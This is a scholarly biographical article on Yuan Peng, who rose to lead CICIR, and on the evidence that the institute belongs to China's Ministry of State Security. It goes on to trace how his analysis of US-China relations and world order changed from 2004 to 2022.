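# Yuan Peng: career of a Chinese specialist on the United States

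## CICIR and its ties to the Ministry of State Security

Yuan Peng (袁鹏), a Chinese specialist on the United States, rose through the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign-policy research body in Beijing, to become its president. In early 2023, according to press reports, he became a vice minister of state security under a new name, Yuan Yikun (袁亦鲲). American scholars and diplomats had known him for years as an academic. How large a step the reported move was depends on how closely CICIR is tied to the ministry.

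### Origins and work of the institute

CICIR grew out of the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence work. Shambaugh's 2002 survey, *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, traces its roots to the war with Japan, when the party gathered information on the American observers (the Dixie Mission) and the Soviet representatives at its base in Yan'an. CICIR became an institute in 1965. At about that time, according to a memoir by former officers cited in Joske and Jeon's *Redesigning state security* (2025), open-source research was the job of the 4th Bureau of the Central Investigation Department, then the party's foreign intelligence service. Joske and Jeon identify that bureau as CICIR's predecessor.

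During the Cultural Revolution, when China's other international relations institutes closed, CICIR sent its staff to the countryside in turns and kept a core group at work. By 1969 it was back at full strength. Its analysts apparently helped the leadership understand the change in US policy toward China and prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon. In 1980 CICIR became an "open" unit, whose staff could meet foreigners. Shambaugh says the purpose was to improve intelligence collection. CICIR's own website has treated 1980 as its founding year, leaving out the previous fifteen years.

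That detail about the website comes from *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US government office that studied published foreign material. The profile is the fullest public description of CICIR's organisation and dates from when Yuan ran the American department. CICIR then had 380 researchers and administrators, of whom 150 were research fellows or associate fellows. It had eleven research institutes, some covering regions (such as the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Latin America) and others covering subjects such as arms control, the world economy and information security. Eight smaller centres covered topics such as counter-terrorism, Taiwan and crisis management, and two other divisions covered Korea and Central Asia. CICIR also trained graduate students and could award master's degrees and doctorates.

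CICIR published three publicly available periodicals. The main one, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* (Contemporary International Relations), dates from 1981 and has come out monthly since 1993. The other two were an English journal of the same name and a monthly of reference material called *Guoji Ziliao Xinxi* (International Data Information). The Open Source Center counted articles in the first two from mid-2009 to the end of 2010, leaving out those on Chinese domestic affairs, and found that 53 percent in the Chinese journal and 60 percent in the English one were about the United States or its relations with China. CICIR's own researchers wrote only 26 percent of the Chinese journal's articles, fewer than scholars at other leading universities and think tanks did.

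Outsiders see less of what CICIR writes for Chinese leaders. Shambaugh describes internal and classified channels to government readers, and a good deal of work tied to official travel, including biographies of the foreigners a leader was about to meet, the political situation in their country, and what they had said about China and Taiwan. Reports occasionally reach the press. Lee (2020), in *China's think tanks*, recounts that in May 2020 a newspaper described an internal CICIR report warning that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could lead to confrontation with the United States.

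The influence of these papers has varied. Shambaugh thought CICIR's influence had been fading since the mid-1990s, as senior analysts retired or died and the Foreign Ministry came to dominate policy. More recent writers rate it higher. Greitens (2025) notes in *Counter-Espionage and State Security* that CICIR houses the country's flagship research institute on Xi Jinping's security doctrine.

The institute regularly receives foreign visitors. Its list of meetings from October 2010 to May 2011 includes the US ambassador, Jon Huntsman, and former president Jimmy Carter, along with many embassy counsellors. Yuan received the Danish ambassador in January 2011, the head of the Dutch embassy's political department in early March and an Australian political counsellor two weeks later, each time to discuss relations between China and the United States. China's ambassadors to Russia and Zimbabwe also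 visited the institute in February 2011.

### The ministry

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence agency. The government created it in 1983 by merging the Central Investigation Department with the counter-intelligence department of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to Greitens, one motive was fear of foreign infiltration as the country opened up, and the ministry has kept a strong domestic focus ever since.

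The Ministry of State Security does work that most countries split between agencies. A New York Times article of December 2023, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge CIA*, compares the ministry to the CIA and the FBI combined. Abroad, its officers recruit sources, cultivate foreign elites, break into computer networks and guard Chinese diplomatic missions. At home they hunt spies, with powers of surveillance and law enforcement, and act against political dissent. The ministry also analyses intelligence, and CICIR contributes to that work.

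Joske and Jeon count at least 20 numbered "operational bureaus" inside the ministry. No official organisation chart has become public, and the numbers change when the ministry reorganises, so outsiders piece the structure together from scattered references in yearbooks, conference lists and officials' biographies. This causes much of the confusion about CICIR's status.

### Evidence for the tie

The Open Source Center found in 2011 that CICIR's website listed research for "relevant government departments" and projects commissioned by the government, but did not mention the ministry. The omission does little to settle whether the two are tied, because an intelligence body would have reason not to disclose the connection.

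Press and think-tank descriptions are far more direct, and they agree. The New York Times article calls CICIR "the main MSS research institute". The South China Morning Post's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* page describes it as affiliated with the ministry, and CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates CICIR's work, places it "under" the ministry. Their agreement provides less support than it seems to, because these are one-line labels given without evidence, and their writers may well have relied on the same few earlier studies.

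Later writers have kept citing the Open Source Center's assessment because a government produced it, but it is not a release of secret intelligence. It draws only on media sources, and the Center did not coordinate the text with other parts of the US government. It cites Shambaugh for the ministry's funding of CICIR, so the two sources are not independent on that point. For much else it cites Hong Kong magazines, including *Cheng Ming*, which it describes as prone to sensationalism. Its most valuable item is a January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the official Xinhua News Agency, that called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry, a rare admission in the mainland press.

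The strongest evidence that CICIR belongs to the ministry concerns its bureau number. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, identified CICIR as the ministry's 11th Bureau in his 2022 book *Spies and Lies*, and his article with Jeon, in a peer-reviewed journal, sets out the sources. A 1994 Xinhua bibliography names the MSS's 11th Bureau as the producer of *Guoji Ziliao Xinxi*, a reference monthly that CICIR lists among its own publications. If both attributions are right, the bureau and the institute are one body. A former adviser to the party leader Zhao Ziyang also recalled that a participant in a 1980s roundtable, publicly a CICIR researcher, was a deputy division head in the ministry's 8th Bureau. In 2013 a photograph on Xinhua's website showed Fu Mengzi, a CICIR vice president, speaking in front of a partly hidden text that gave his title as deputy chief of "a ministry's research bureau".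 Joske and Jeon take the unnamed ministry to be the MSS, where CICIR's internal name is the Research Bureau, and the other evidence makes that hard to dispute.

Joske and Jeon's account also resolves an old disagreement over CICIR's bureau number. *Cheng Ming* claimed in the 1990s that CICIR was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". A rival magazine, *Chien Shao*, replied in 2006 that the 8th Bureau was the one that tracked and arrested foreign spies. Each was right about a different period. CICIR was the 8th Bureau in the 1980s and the 11th from the 1990s, after which the counter-espionage bureau used the number 8. The ministry renumbered its bureaus again in late 2018 or 2019, and Joske and Jeon give no number for CICIR since then. "11th Bureau" is therefore a sound label for the institute where Yuan made his career, but it may have been out of date for most of his presidency, which began in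 about 2018.

Shambaugh reports that in 1999 the leadership moved CICIR from the ministry back under the party's Central Committee. But he also writes in the same survey that the ministry still "pays most of the bills", and that CICIR answers to both the ministry and the Central Committee's Foreign Affairs Office. The *Liaowang* article and the photograph of Fu both date from well after 1999. Most likely, CICIR served both the ministry and the party, and the transfer changed who set its tasks more than which body it belonged to.

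### Three separate claims

Writers on CICIR often fail to distinguish between three claims that are not equally well supported: that the institute belongs to the ministry, that its scholars supply the ministry with analysis, and that a particular scholar is an intelligence officer.

CICIR almost certainly belongs to the ministry, although the ministry publishes no organisation chart. Chinese official sources from 1994 and 2009 support this, as does every foreign specialist cited here.

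There is also good evidence, at least in general terms, that CICIR supplies analysis to the ministry. Open-source research for the leadership was the unit's job before the ministry existed, and *Liaowang* confirmed that CICIR provides research to the MSS. How the ministry uses that research is much less clear. *Cheng Ming* reported in 1996 that the ministry checked reports from secret channels against CICIR's press compilations before sending them to the Politburo. This is plausible, but the only source is a magazine of doubtful reliability. Shambaugh names the party's Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the top body for foreign policy, as CICIR's principal customer. CICIR's analysts may therefore have been writing for the party leadership at least as much as for the ministry that paid them.

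Whether a scholar is an intelligence officer has to be settled case by case, and there is little evidence about Yuan. The term is also ambiguous. If CICIR is a bureau of the ministry, its permanent staff are presumably ministry employees in some sense, as CIA analysts are employees of the CIA, but they do not necessarily recruit agents or work under false identities. Fu Mengzi's double title is good evidence of rank inside the system, and it suggests that whoever was president of CICIR also held the title of bureau chief. For Yuan, this is still an inference from a colleague's case.

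Claims about other individuals often go beyond the evidence for them. The Washington Times (2011) described Cui Liru, then CICIR's president, as a longtime MSS officer working undercover. The Open Source Center profile, finished a month earlier, lists Cui's research posts and two years at China's mission to the United Nations, but does not say he was an MSS officer. The profile does quote Shambaugh's remark that CICIR's leaders "all share lengthy and shadowy careers in the intelligence service", but Shambaugh wrote that in 2002 about an earlier leadership, and the profile notes that he did not elaborate. It also repeats a newsletter's report that three CICIR researchers went to Ukraine to "glean social and political information", a description that would also fit an academic field trip. The profile dates the trip to October 2007 but cites the newsletter's March 2007 issue, so at least one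 of the dates is wrong. Two earlier presidents of CICIR, Geng Huichang and Lu Zhongwei, later held senior posts in the ministry, which shows that people moved from one to the other but not what either man did before he moved.

### Channel or front

Many foreign scholars have known about the tie and gone to CICIR anyway. They argue that its people are well informed and close to power, and that its publications give early notice of policy. Shambaugh points out that the harsh criticism of the United States in China's 2000 defence white paper surprised many analysts, although journals of the civilian and military think tanks had published the same points over the previous year. He describes these think tanks as a group as "serious professional research institutions" and says outsiders should not dismiss them as purveyors of propaganda. CSIS translates CICIR articles based on a similar judgement.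 According to the New York Times, some of the American scholars who met Yuan considered him a coolheaded observer of Washington.

Others see CICIR as a front for the ministry. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Personnel Changes at the PRC's Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis* calls it a "white glove", a Chinese expression for a go-between that keeps its principal's hands clean. Shambaugh also provides some of the evidence for this view. He writes that think-tank staff pass what they hear from foreigners back into the system, carry messages that cannot go through official channels, and try to use foreign acquaintances to influence their governments. The day after he gave a talk at a Xinhua research centre in Beijing, he visited another institute with ties to the army and the MSS, whose staff already had a typed record of the talk, stamped for internal reference. Neither place was CICIR,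 but a visitor there could reasonably expect the same.

The two views are largely compatible on intelligence collection, since a conversation can be useful to the visitor and still end up in a report. The Washington Times article also describes collection in the other direction, with consultants paid by the CIA travelling to CICIR every year for discussions. The main disagreement is over deception. The same newspaper reported that disinformation from CICIR had entered American intelligence products, which would be a serious charge against the institute's scholarship, but it attributed the claim to unnamed officials.

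The best-documented case of Chinese intelligence officers deceiving foreign scholars involves China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank run by the ministry's Social Investigation Bureau, rather than CICIR. In *Spies and Lies*, an interview about his book, Joske told Kuo (2023) that the bureau was the book's main subject. Undercover officers at the think tank posed as reformers, assured visitors that China would rise peacefully and "inevitably" become a democracy, and in some cases tried to blackmail or corrupt them. The bureau recruited sources and sought to influence foreign elites, while CICIR did research. Joske's findings about the officers at China Reform Forum are not evidence about Yuan or his colleagues.

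## Education and rise through American studies, to 2018

Yuan received his doctorate in world history from Northeast Normal University in 1997, according to *Dr. Peng Yuan*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group on whose board he once sat. His public profiles do not include the subject of his thesis.

Sources disagree about Yuan's year of birth. NTI gives 1963, while David Ownby, who translates Chinese intellectuals into English, gives 1967 in his introduction to an interview with Yuan (2020), *Political Gamesmanship and American Chaos*. Neither cites a document, and either year would fit a doctorate in 1997. The earlier year has better support, because an organisation usually gets a board member's biography from the member, and the rest of NTI's profile agrees with other records. Ownby mentions 1967 only in brackets, in an introduction where he gets CICIR's name slightly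 wrong and, in one footnote, mistakes Peng for the surname.

### Early posts and two stays in Washington

Little is publicly known about Yuan's early career. He was a visiting scholar at the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, in 1999–2000. The profiles that mention this stay list neither a paper from it nor his employer at the time.

The earliest dated evidence that he worked at CICIR is a Brookings press release of 3 September 2003, *New Class of Visiting Fellows Joins Center for Northeast Asian Policy Studies* (2003). It describes him as deputy director and associate professor at CICIR's American studies centre, and as a lecturer in history at Hubei University. He had probably joined CICIR some years earlier, since deputy director is not a post for a newcomer. The lectureship suggests that he began as a university teacher, but the release gives no dates for it.

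The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, brought a few mid-career fellows from Northeast Asia each year for ten months of research and meetings with American officials and academics. Yuan's group included a Russian professor, a South Korean researcher and a Japanese diplomat. Yuan studied Taiwan as a problem between Washington and Beijing, and the fifth member, a Washington correspondent for Taiwanese television, studied why Taiwan's government had trouble with Washington. The group ended its stay with a Brookings panel, *Perceptions of U.S. Policy in Northeast Asia*. The web page for Yuan's fellowship paper wrongly dates his stay to 2001–2002. The press release and Brookings' list of past fellows both give 2003–2004.

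### The book on think tanks

Yuan published *American Think-Tanks and Their Attitudes toward China* (美国思想库及其对华倾向) with Current Affairs Press in Beijing in 2003. A Chinese profile of him in 2015 singled out only this title. The profiles that list the book do not summarise its argument, but the paper he wrote at Brookings in 2004 gives some idea of how he saw think tanks.

In that paper he counted "influential conservative think tanks" among the forces holding back cooperation with China, along with the Defense Department and Congress. He named the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Project for the New American Century. He paid most attention to Heritage, which had held a conference in February 2004 on "rethinking" the US one-China policy. Yuan took this as a sign that people in Washington were pressing the government to abandon the policy. He treated these institutions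 as political actors whose views could become policy. He also relied on American scholars for much of his argument, and thanked Richard Bush, who ran the fellowship programme, for helping him develop one of its points. The discussion concerns Taiwan, so it is at best a partial guide to a book about attitudes toward China in general.

### The 2004 paper on Taiwan

Yuan (2004), in *The Taiwan Issue in the Context of New Sino-U.S. Strategic Cooperation*, called relations between China and the United States the most mature since 1972. His evidence included the FBI's new office in Beijing, renewed visits between the two militaries, and joint work on the talks over North Korea's nuclear programme.

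Yuan thought China and the United States cooperated because the United States needed help from regional powers to lead the world, and China needed good relations with the United States to modernise. He considered it superficial to argue, as most people did, that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Iraq war and the North Korean crisis had distracted Washington from containing China. China's leaders were gradually learning to live with a single superpower, he wrote, and "acceptance rather than denial of this reality is the wisest choice." But he warned that if terrorism and Iraq faded as American concerns, relations would quite possibly return to strategic competition.

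Taiwan was the main obstacle. Its president, Chen Shui-bian, had won re-election in March 2004, and Beijing believed he meant to declare formal independence. Yuan distinguished a Taiwanese identity from a wish for independence. He thought the identity had grown naturally out of a separate history, and that people could feel both Taiwanese and Chinese. But he also argued, drawing on the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, that politicians could build on it. He thought Chen and his predecessor, Lee Teng-hui, had done so with new textbooks, passports marked "Taiwan" and a referendum.

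Yuan blamed the growth of the independence movement mainly on Lee, Chen and American support, and did not accept democracy as the explanation. He granted that Beijing's own conduct, such as its missile build-up on the coast facing Taiwan, was partly to blame. President George W. Bush had warned Chen in December 2003 against changing the status quo, but two months later a State Department official told a congressional commission that Washington had not said it opposed the referendum. Yuan argued that Chen could reasonably conclude that he could ignore the president's warning. Yuan's account of these mixed signals is detailed and well sourced, but his account of Taiwan's voters is weaker. He mentions their fear of an authoritarian mainland mostly as something for politicians to exploit, and hardly considers whether it was justified.

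Yuan thought the danger was war through miscalculation. Chen's government believed Beijing was bluffing, but Yuan wrote that China's leaders would "rather fight and lose a war with the United States" than accept the loss of Taiwan. He listed Chinese errors too. Some Chinese academics and officers wanted to rethink economic links with the island because these had not led to political union, and they credited the missiles with holding back the independence movement. Yuan thought China might also wrongly conclude that Iraq and North Korea gave it a rare chance to attack.

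Yuan's remedy was a "second normalization", by which he meant a new understanding to follow the one that began in 1972. He made five proposals:

- Washington should clarify its one-China policy, using Beijing's newer wording that the mainland and Taiwan both belong to China.
- The two governments should reject the claim that the status quo is an independent Taiwan.
- They should discuss American arms sales to Taiwan and China's missile deployments together.
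- Each should rethink its interests. The United States should ask whether Taiwan's democracy mattered more to it than stability in the strait, and China should ask whether its "one country, two systems" formula could work in Taiwan.
- Washington should say that it "opposes" independence, not just that it does "not support" it.

In return, China would help against terrorism and North Korea, and might even help Taiwan join the World Health Organization. Most of the concessions would come from the United States, and Yuan expected China to become more flexible only after Washington had made "the correct choice". But he was willing to discuss a federation or confederation with Taiwan, which went well beyond the official formula.

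### Running American studies at CICIR

Yuan became director of the Institute of American Studies between 2004, when his fellowship ended, and 2011, when the Open Source Center described CICIR's departments. At some point he was also assistant president of CICIR. The Wilson Center's *Peng Yuan*, an undated speaker's page, lists him as holding both positions at once.

He was a vice president by November 2015, the date of Huanqiu's *袁鹏* (2015), a profile on the website of the Beijing newspaper Global Times. The promotion may have come earlier. China-US Focus' *Yuan Peng*, an author page on an English-language website about relations between the two countries, lists him as vice president above articles from as early as 2011, but the same heading covers one from January 2020, when he was already president. He no longer headed the American institute by November 2016, when Da Wei was its director.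 He was still a vice president on 12 July 2018, the date of an interview listed on Gateway House's *Yuan Peng*, a page from an Indian think tank.

As director of American studies, Yuan ran the department that covered the main subject of CICIR's journals. He supervised doctoral students and wrote or edited books, including a 2013 volume on how China, the United States and "third parties" could accommodate one another in the Asia-Pacific and a 2016 volume on the history of world order. He also published an article in English, *Sino-American relations: new changes and new challenges*, in the Australian Journal of International Affairs in 2007. He presumably wrote for China's leaders too, as CICIR's analysts do, but the record of his work from these years contains only his publications and public remarks.

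Much of Yuan's job was explaining the United States to Chinese readers and viewers. According to Huanqiu, he had published more than 200 articles by late 2015, in outlets including People's Daily, Global Times and CICIR's journal. He gave interviews to the state broadcaster CCTV and to Phoenix Television, and held standing appointments as a commentator for People's Daily and an expert for Xinhua. He was also a guest professor at China's National Defense University and sat on an advisory committee of Peking University's centre for strategic studies.

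He met American scholars regularly in both China and the United States. At the Wilson Center he spoke about China and Latin America. *Toward a New Model of Major Power Relations* (Podesta, Tung and colleagues, 2013) lists him among the Chinese scholars in a joint project on how to put into practice an idea that Xi Jinping had raised in Washington in 2012. In November 2016, six days after Donald Trump's election, CICIR cosponsored a panel in Beijing at which Yuan and Da Wei appeared with American specialists, including a former White House China director. The Carnegie Endowment's summary, *U.S.-China Relations Under a New American Administration* (2016), reports that more and more Chinese analysts thought Trump would suit China better than Hillary Clinton. One panellist warned that their expectation of an inward-looking United States could prove dangerously wrong. The summary does not attribute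 remarks to speakers, so it does not show which side Yuan took.

Huanqiu and CIIDS's *Yuan Peng*, a page from a Chinese strategy institute where he was an executive director, both list him as a director of China Reform Forum, the think tank that Joske identified as a front for the Ministry of State Security. The post formally connected Yuan to a second body under the ministry, besides CICIR. However, council seats can be honorary, and neither profile describes what he did there. The post does not show that he took part in the forum's undercover work or knew of it.

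### A darker view of Washington

Between 2011 and 2017 Yuan grew much more pessimistic about relations with the United States. The change is clearest in his articles for China-US Focus, because the outlet and the foreign audience stayed the same. In October 2011 he wrote there that the two countries had opened "a new historic page" of peaceful coexistence between big powers with different systems. In August 2012 he called China's surroundings chaotic, but still saw opportunities and advised against rash reactions. By October 2016 he thought many of the old reasons for cooperation had disappeared.

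Yuan (2016), in *Four Changes in China-U.S. Relations*, dated the shift to 2008. The financial crisis and long wars had weakened the United States while China became the world's second-largest economy. Americans began to see a contest between number two and number one, although Yuan thought they often exaggerated China's gains. Washington then turned its attention from terrorism to Asia. Yuan described President Obama's "pivot to Asia" as expansion aimed at China. He saw China's Belt and Road investment programme and its island-building in the South China Sea as responses to that pressure, and thought others mistook them for an attempt to drive the United States out of the region.

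In earlier periods, China and the United States had shared a common purpose: first opposing the Soviet Union, then globalisation, then trade and counter-terrorism. Yuan saw nothing comparable to replace these. Even trade, the "ballast" of the relationship, could cause friction as the two economies competed more and complemented each other less. The tariff war that began in 2018 bore this out. He also worried that disputes involving other countries, from Japan and the Philippines to Ukraine, were spilling over into the relationship, and that domestic politics was making it harder to manage. American businesses, once China's strongest supporters in Washington, were now calling for more pressure on it.

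The article is more persuasive on the loss of common purposes than on who was to blame, because it presents every Chinese move as a reaction to an American one. Its claim that the two countries faced full-scale confrontation "for the first time in a century" also does not account for the Korean War. The change in his view was less of a reversal than it looks. In 2004 he had said that competition would probably return once Washington lost interest in terrorism and Iraq, and by 2016 he believed this had happened. His attitude to American power in Asia had changed more. In 2004 he had counted China's acceptance of US forces in the region as progress.

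He still favored cooperation with the United States. In the title of a journal article that year, *世界新秩序呼唤中美新型大国关系* (Yuan, 2016), he called for a new type of relationship between the two powers. In December 2016 he told readers of China-US Focus that the United States and China were becoming "eldest" and "second brother", and that Trump would need to be pragmatic to preserve their interdependence.

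A month later, Yuan (2017) discussed America's domestic problems for a Chinese audience in *America Needs Profound Political Reform*. He found five "contradictions" in the 2016 election: between classes, regions, ethnic groups, generations, and sexes and sexual orientations. He wrote that inequality and immigration had sharpened them, but he mainly blamed politics. American capitalism had survived, he argued, by reforming itself periodically, at the founding, in the Progressive era around 1900 and under Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and it needed a fourth round of reform after the Cold War. In his view, Bill Clinton was too pleased with prosperity to attempt one, Bush lost his chance to the 2001 attacks and two wars, and Obama lacked the power.

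Yuan argued that past reforms had needed unity between the parties, a strong leader and a way to shift risk abroad. He thought Trump offered at most strong leadership, and that a "strong man" was only a step from a "madman". He therefore expected Trump to shift risk abroad by turning on outsiders, with China and Mexico as the economic targets. The prediction about China was sound, but the history behind it is thin. Yuan tested his three conditions only against the Progressive era and the New Deal, and the New Deal began years before the war that supposedly helped it. The published English translation makes this worse with the claim that the Second World War "prompted the creation" of the New Deal. In the Chinese, Yuan wrote only that the war helped it.

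Yuan (2017) noted in *Great security challenges ahead*, a China Daily feature, that by the end of his first year Trump had neither abandoned the one-China policy nor imposed the 45 percent tariffs that China had feared. But Yuan complained that Washington had not been half as sincere as Beijing about cooperation and still saw China as a rival.

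## President of CICIR and his main writings, about 2018 to 2023

Yuan became president of CICIR between 12 July 2018, when he gave an interview as vice president, and 12 November 2019, when he visited Tongji University in Shanghai as president. Tongji's news item on the visit, *CICIR President Yuan Peng visits SPSIR for academic exchange* (2019), is the earliest dated evidence of him in the post. Titles on author pages do not narrow this range because some, such as the one on China-US Focus, were out of date.

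While president, Yuan sat on the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The dates of his term are uncertain. NTI now lists him as a former board member, but its profile still gives the CICIR presidency as his current job. An older copy of the page does not call him a former member and includes a photograph whose file path is dated October 2021, which suggests that he was on the board by then. The profile also lists him as vice chairman of the Chinese Society of International Relations and as an executive director of two national associations, one for American studies and one for Taiwan studies.

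At Tongji he spoke to a dozen or so teachers and students about the trade war. He thought the dispute came from the structural changes in the US-China relationship that he had described in 2016. He called the tariffs a strategic experiment in hurting China without fighting it, and said both American parties backed the experiment. In his view, the tariffs' real targets were China's high-tech industry and its development model.

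His advice to Beijing was cautious. He said China should be ready to talk but not fear a trade war, and should treat crisis management as a matter of strategy. He also advised it to think through the worst cases over Taiwan and find a new role for trade as the "ballast stone" of the relationship. The university's English summary is loose in places, so it is more reliable for his themes than for his wording.

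### The book on 400 years of world order

Much of what Yuan wrote as president built on an earlier book, *Changes Unseen in 400 Years: From Westphalia to a New World Order*. NTI, which lists the book by its subtitle, and Leonard (2026), in *A New World Disorder?*, both say CITIC Press published it in 2016, when Yuan was a vice president.

According to a summary of the argument by Mark Leonard, director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, the 400 years begin with the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Yuan treated it as the first major event in the making of the present world order. The second was the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the third was the Yalta Conference, where the Allies planned the peace near the end of the Second World War.

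Yuan argued that a fourth change was now under way, with four causes:

- Population was growing in Africa and Asia.
- A fourth industrial revolution was changing technology.
- The climate was forcing a move to new sources of energy.
- Power was shifting from the West to the East.

The rivalry between China and the United States was part of this larger change, and its outcome would matter as much as the earlier settlements had.

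The scheme shows simply why the rivalry might be more than a trade dispute, but the comparison is loose. The first three changes were settlements after great wars, and the victors largely wrote the terms. The fourth is a set of slow trends without a war or peace conference, so the earlier cases offer little guidance on how a new order would emerge from it. The sequence also omits the Congress of Vienna, which reordered Europe in 1815 after the Napoleonic Wars.

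### The pandemic essay

Yuan returned to this history in May 2020 in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Major Changes Unseen in Centuries*, which he signed as CICIR's president in the institute's Chinese journal. He now treated the pandemic as a substitute for the missing war, writing that it had hit the international order as hard as a world war.

In Yuan's account, the international order was already weak after the end of the Cold War, the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and Trump's election. Its main pillars still stood, but the World Trade Organization was losing its functions, arms control was close to collapse, and the United States was less able and less willing to lead. For Yuan, the essence of the "changes unseen in a century" was that the old order could not continue and nobody had yet built a new one.

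Yuan compared 2020 to the years after 1918, when Britain was in decline but would not give up its leadership, and the United States was rising but could not yet replace it. He saw the United States as now in Britain's position, with enough strength left to stop anyone else from taking its place. He therefore expected American policy toward China to become harsher whoever won the November election. Joe Biden's promise to lead the world again would, in his view, run into political obstruction at home and a changed world abroad. He described China as "large but not strong", with neither the ability nor the wish to take over.

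Yuan nonetheless rejected the idea of a new Cold War, for four reasons:

- The Chinese and American economies were too entangled for either country to bear a long confrontation.
- The Western alliance had weakened, and Europe did not fully share Washington's China policy.
- China's ties with Russia were firm.
- Japan and India wanted to profit from both sides.

Yuan predicted that two economic circles would form, one around the United States and one around China. The United States would build small groups that shut China out of finance, technology and supply chains, while China would deepen its Belt and Road projects. He thought the two circles could not separate completely and that other countries could not depend on only one of them. For three to five years, he expected the world to have no real pole, and he compared this to China's Warring States period.

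Yuan's prediction of exclusive American groupings held up well, but his reasons for ruling out a Cold War held up less well. He wrote that China's relations with Europe were the best in history, but within a year the European Union and China had imposed sanctions on each other. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly clash on their border a month after the essay came out. His economic forecast was too pessimistic. He thought a depression, commonly defined as two years of recession and a fall in output of more than 10 percent, was very possible, and that a vaccine would take at least one to two years to reach the market. The first vaccines were in use by December 2020, and the world economy grew again in 2021.

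Yuan saw the rivalry as a contest between systems, with technology at its centre. He credited China's early control of the virus partly to central command and partly to big data, health-code apps, contact tracing and electronic payment. In his view, Western governments would struggle to copy these tools because of elections, public opinion and an "absolute" idea of freedom and human rights. He expected Washington to cut technological ties faster while attacking China over "digital surveillance". He also expected competition over high technology to be a central issue of world politics, as the arms race had been in the Cold War. He did not mention artificial intelligence.

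The American limits on chip exports to China in October 2022 fit this forecast. The claim about China's system looks weaker in hindsight, because strict controls continued until mass protests broke out in November 2022. Asia Society's *Security* (2024) mentions the protests in connection with Beijing's later efforts to track public opinion. Yuan also treated criticism of surveillance only as an American tactic and did not ask whether any of it was fair.

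The last part of the essay addresses China and is less triumphant than the rest. Yuan kept to the official judgement that the country was still in a "period of strategic opportunity", but warned that the opportunity would be harder to use. Having come through the worst of the epidemic first, China risked being surrounded and blamed. Some African and Latin American countries had begun to ask for debt relief and compensation, which he called a situation China had not faced for decades. He recommended further reform and opening, and a short pause to draw lessons before the next stage of development. He also wanted the authorities to bring order to the clashing opinions on social media, because he believed the country could not move forward without unity of thought.

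### Writing about America, 2020 to 2022

A few weeks later, after the police killing of George Floyd, Yuan gave a Chinese news site an interview on American disorder. Some passages repeat the essay almost word for word, including a comparison of American deaths from the virus with those in the Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq wars. The interview centers on five social "contradictions" from his January 2017 article, but he now listed race first. He argued that Obama's victory had raised the hopes of African Americans, but that a president could do only so much, and that Trump had made racial conflict worse. In his account, the epidemic then killed Black and poor Americans at higher rates, and Floyd's death released the anger.

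Yuan blamed the poor American response to the virus mainly on party politics. He argued that Trump had hesitated between "saving the people and saving Wall Street" because his case for re-election rested on the economy, that the Democrats were playing politics too, and that the president could not direct the states. To show how deep the divisions went, Yuan cited the American economist Raj Chetty's finding that the chance of earning more than one's parents had fallen from about 90 percent to 50 percent, and the American political scientist Stephen Walt's view that the parties treated each other as enemies.

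Ownby, who translated the interview, thought it read more like a New York Times editorial than a Chinese government paper. He also pointed out that its main limit was that Yuan condemned American racism at length but was not free to mention racism in China or the situation in Xinjiang. Ownby thought the interview portrayed an America "whose time has passed". Yuan's own conclusion was less final, as he said that the United States had renewed itself through reform before and that a real transformation would now require a period of hardship. In 2017 he had called for the same reform without saying that hardship must come first.

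In an October 2021 interview with Sina Finance, summarised by CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, Yuan discussed the Biden administration's habit of saying that it dealt with Beijing "from a position of strength". He traced the habit to an old American belief that power decides what is true. He also thought it was partly a defensive response to Chinese talk of a rising East and a declining West.

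He made a similar argument in an assessment of international strategy published in early 2022. According to the New York Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he wrote that Biden's America was "back" in a world that had changed, and that if the United States could not keep up, the world would slip from its control. He added that in a few decades people might look back and judge that the country's "biggest mistake" was "choosing China as an enemy".

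The remark can sound like an appeal for better relations, and it implies that another choice was possible. Yuan also puts the whole responsibility on Washington, as he did in his 2016 article, whereas in 2004 he had found fault with both governments.

### Who first wrote of "changes unseen in a century"

The phrase "great changes unseen in a century," which Xi Jinping made famous and Yuan is often credited with coining, follows a much older pattern. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (Doshi, 2021), an excerpt from a book on Chinese strategy, traces it to 1872, when the Qing statesman Li Hongzhang wrote of changes unseen in 3,000 years as foreign powers pressed on China. Yuan at most adapted a well-known line to a new period.

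Yuan was certainly an early user of the phrase "great changes unseen in a century", and perhaps the first. Doshi quotes his 2009 essay "The Financial Crisis and American Economic Hegemony", which argued that the United States faced a series of grave challenges for the first time in its hegemony, and that these were producing "great changes unseen in a century" that affected the American-led order. Doshi describes the essay as one of the phrase's "first usages". Leonard names Yuan as the first person to apply the phrase to China's place in the modern world order, in essays written after the financial crisis. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, a glossary entry from the Center for Strategic Translation, an American translation project, credits Chinese academics in general. None of these sources presents a search of earlier Chinese writing, which would be needed to show that Yuan used the phrase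 first.

The phrase is harder to trace from Yuan to Xi. According to Doshi, it appeared only a handful of times after 2009, most notably in a 2012 interview with the diplomat Le Yucheng. In January 2017 Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, wrote of changes unseen since the Cold War "or even in a century". Leonard and the Center for Strategic Translation then go straight to Xi's speech at a foreign affairs conference in June 2018. But Xi had already used the phrase in a speech to China's ambassadors on 28 December 2017, which Zhang Yunling, a senior Chinese scholar of international relations, quotes in *对"百年之大变局"的分析与思考* (2019).

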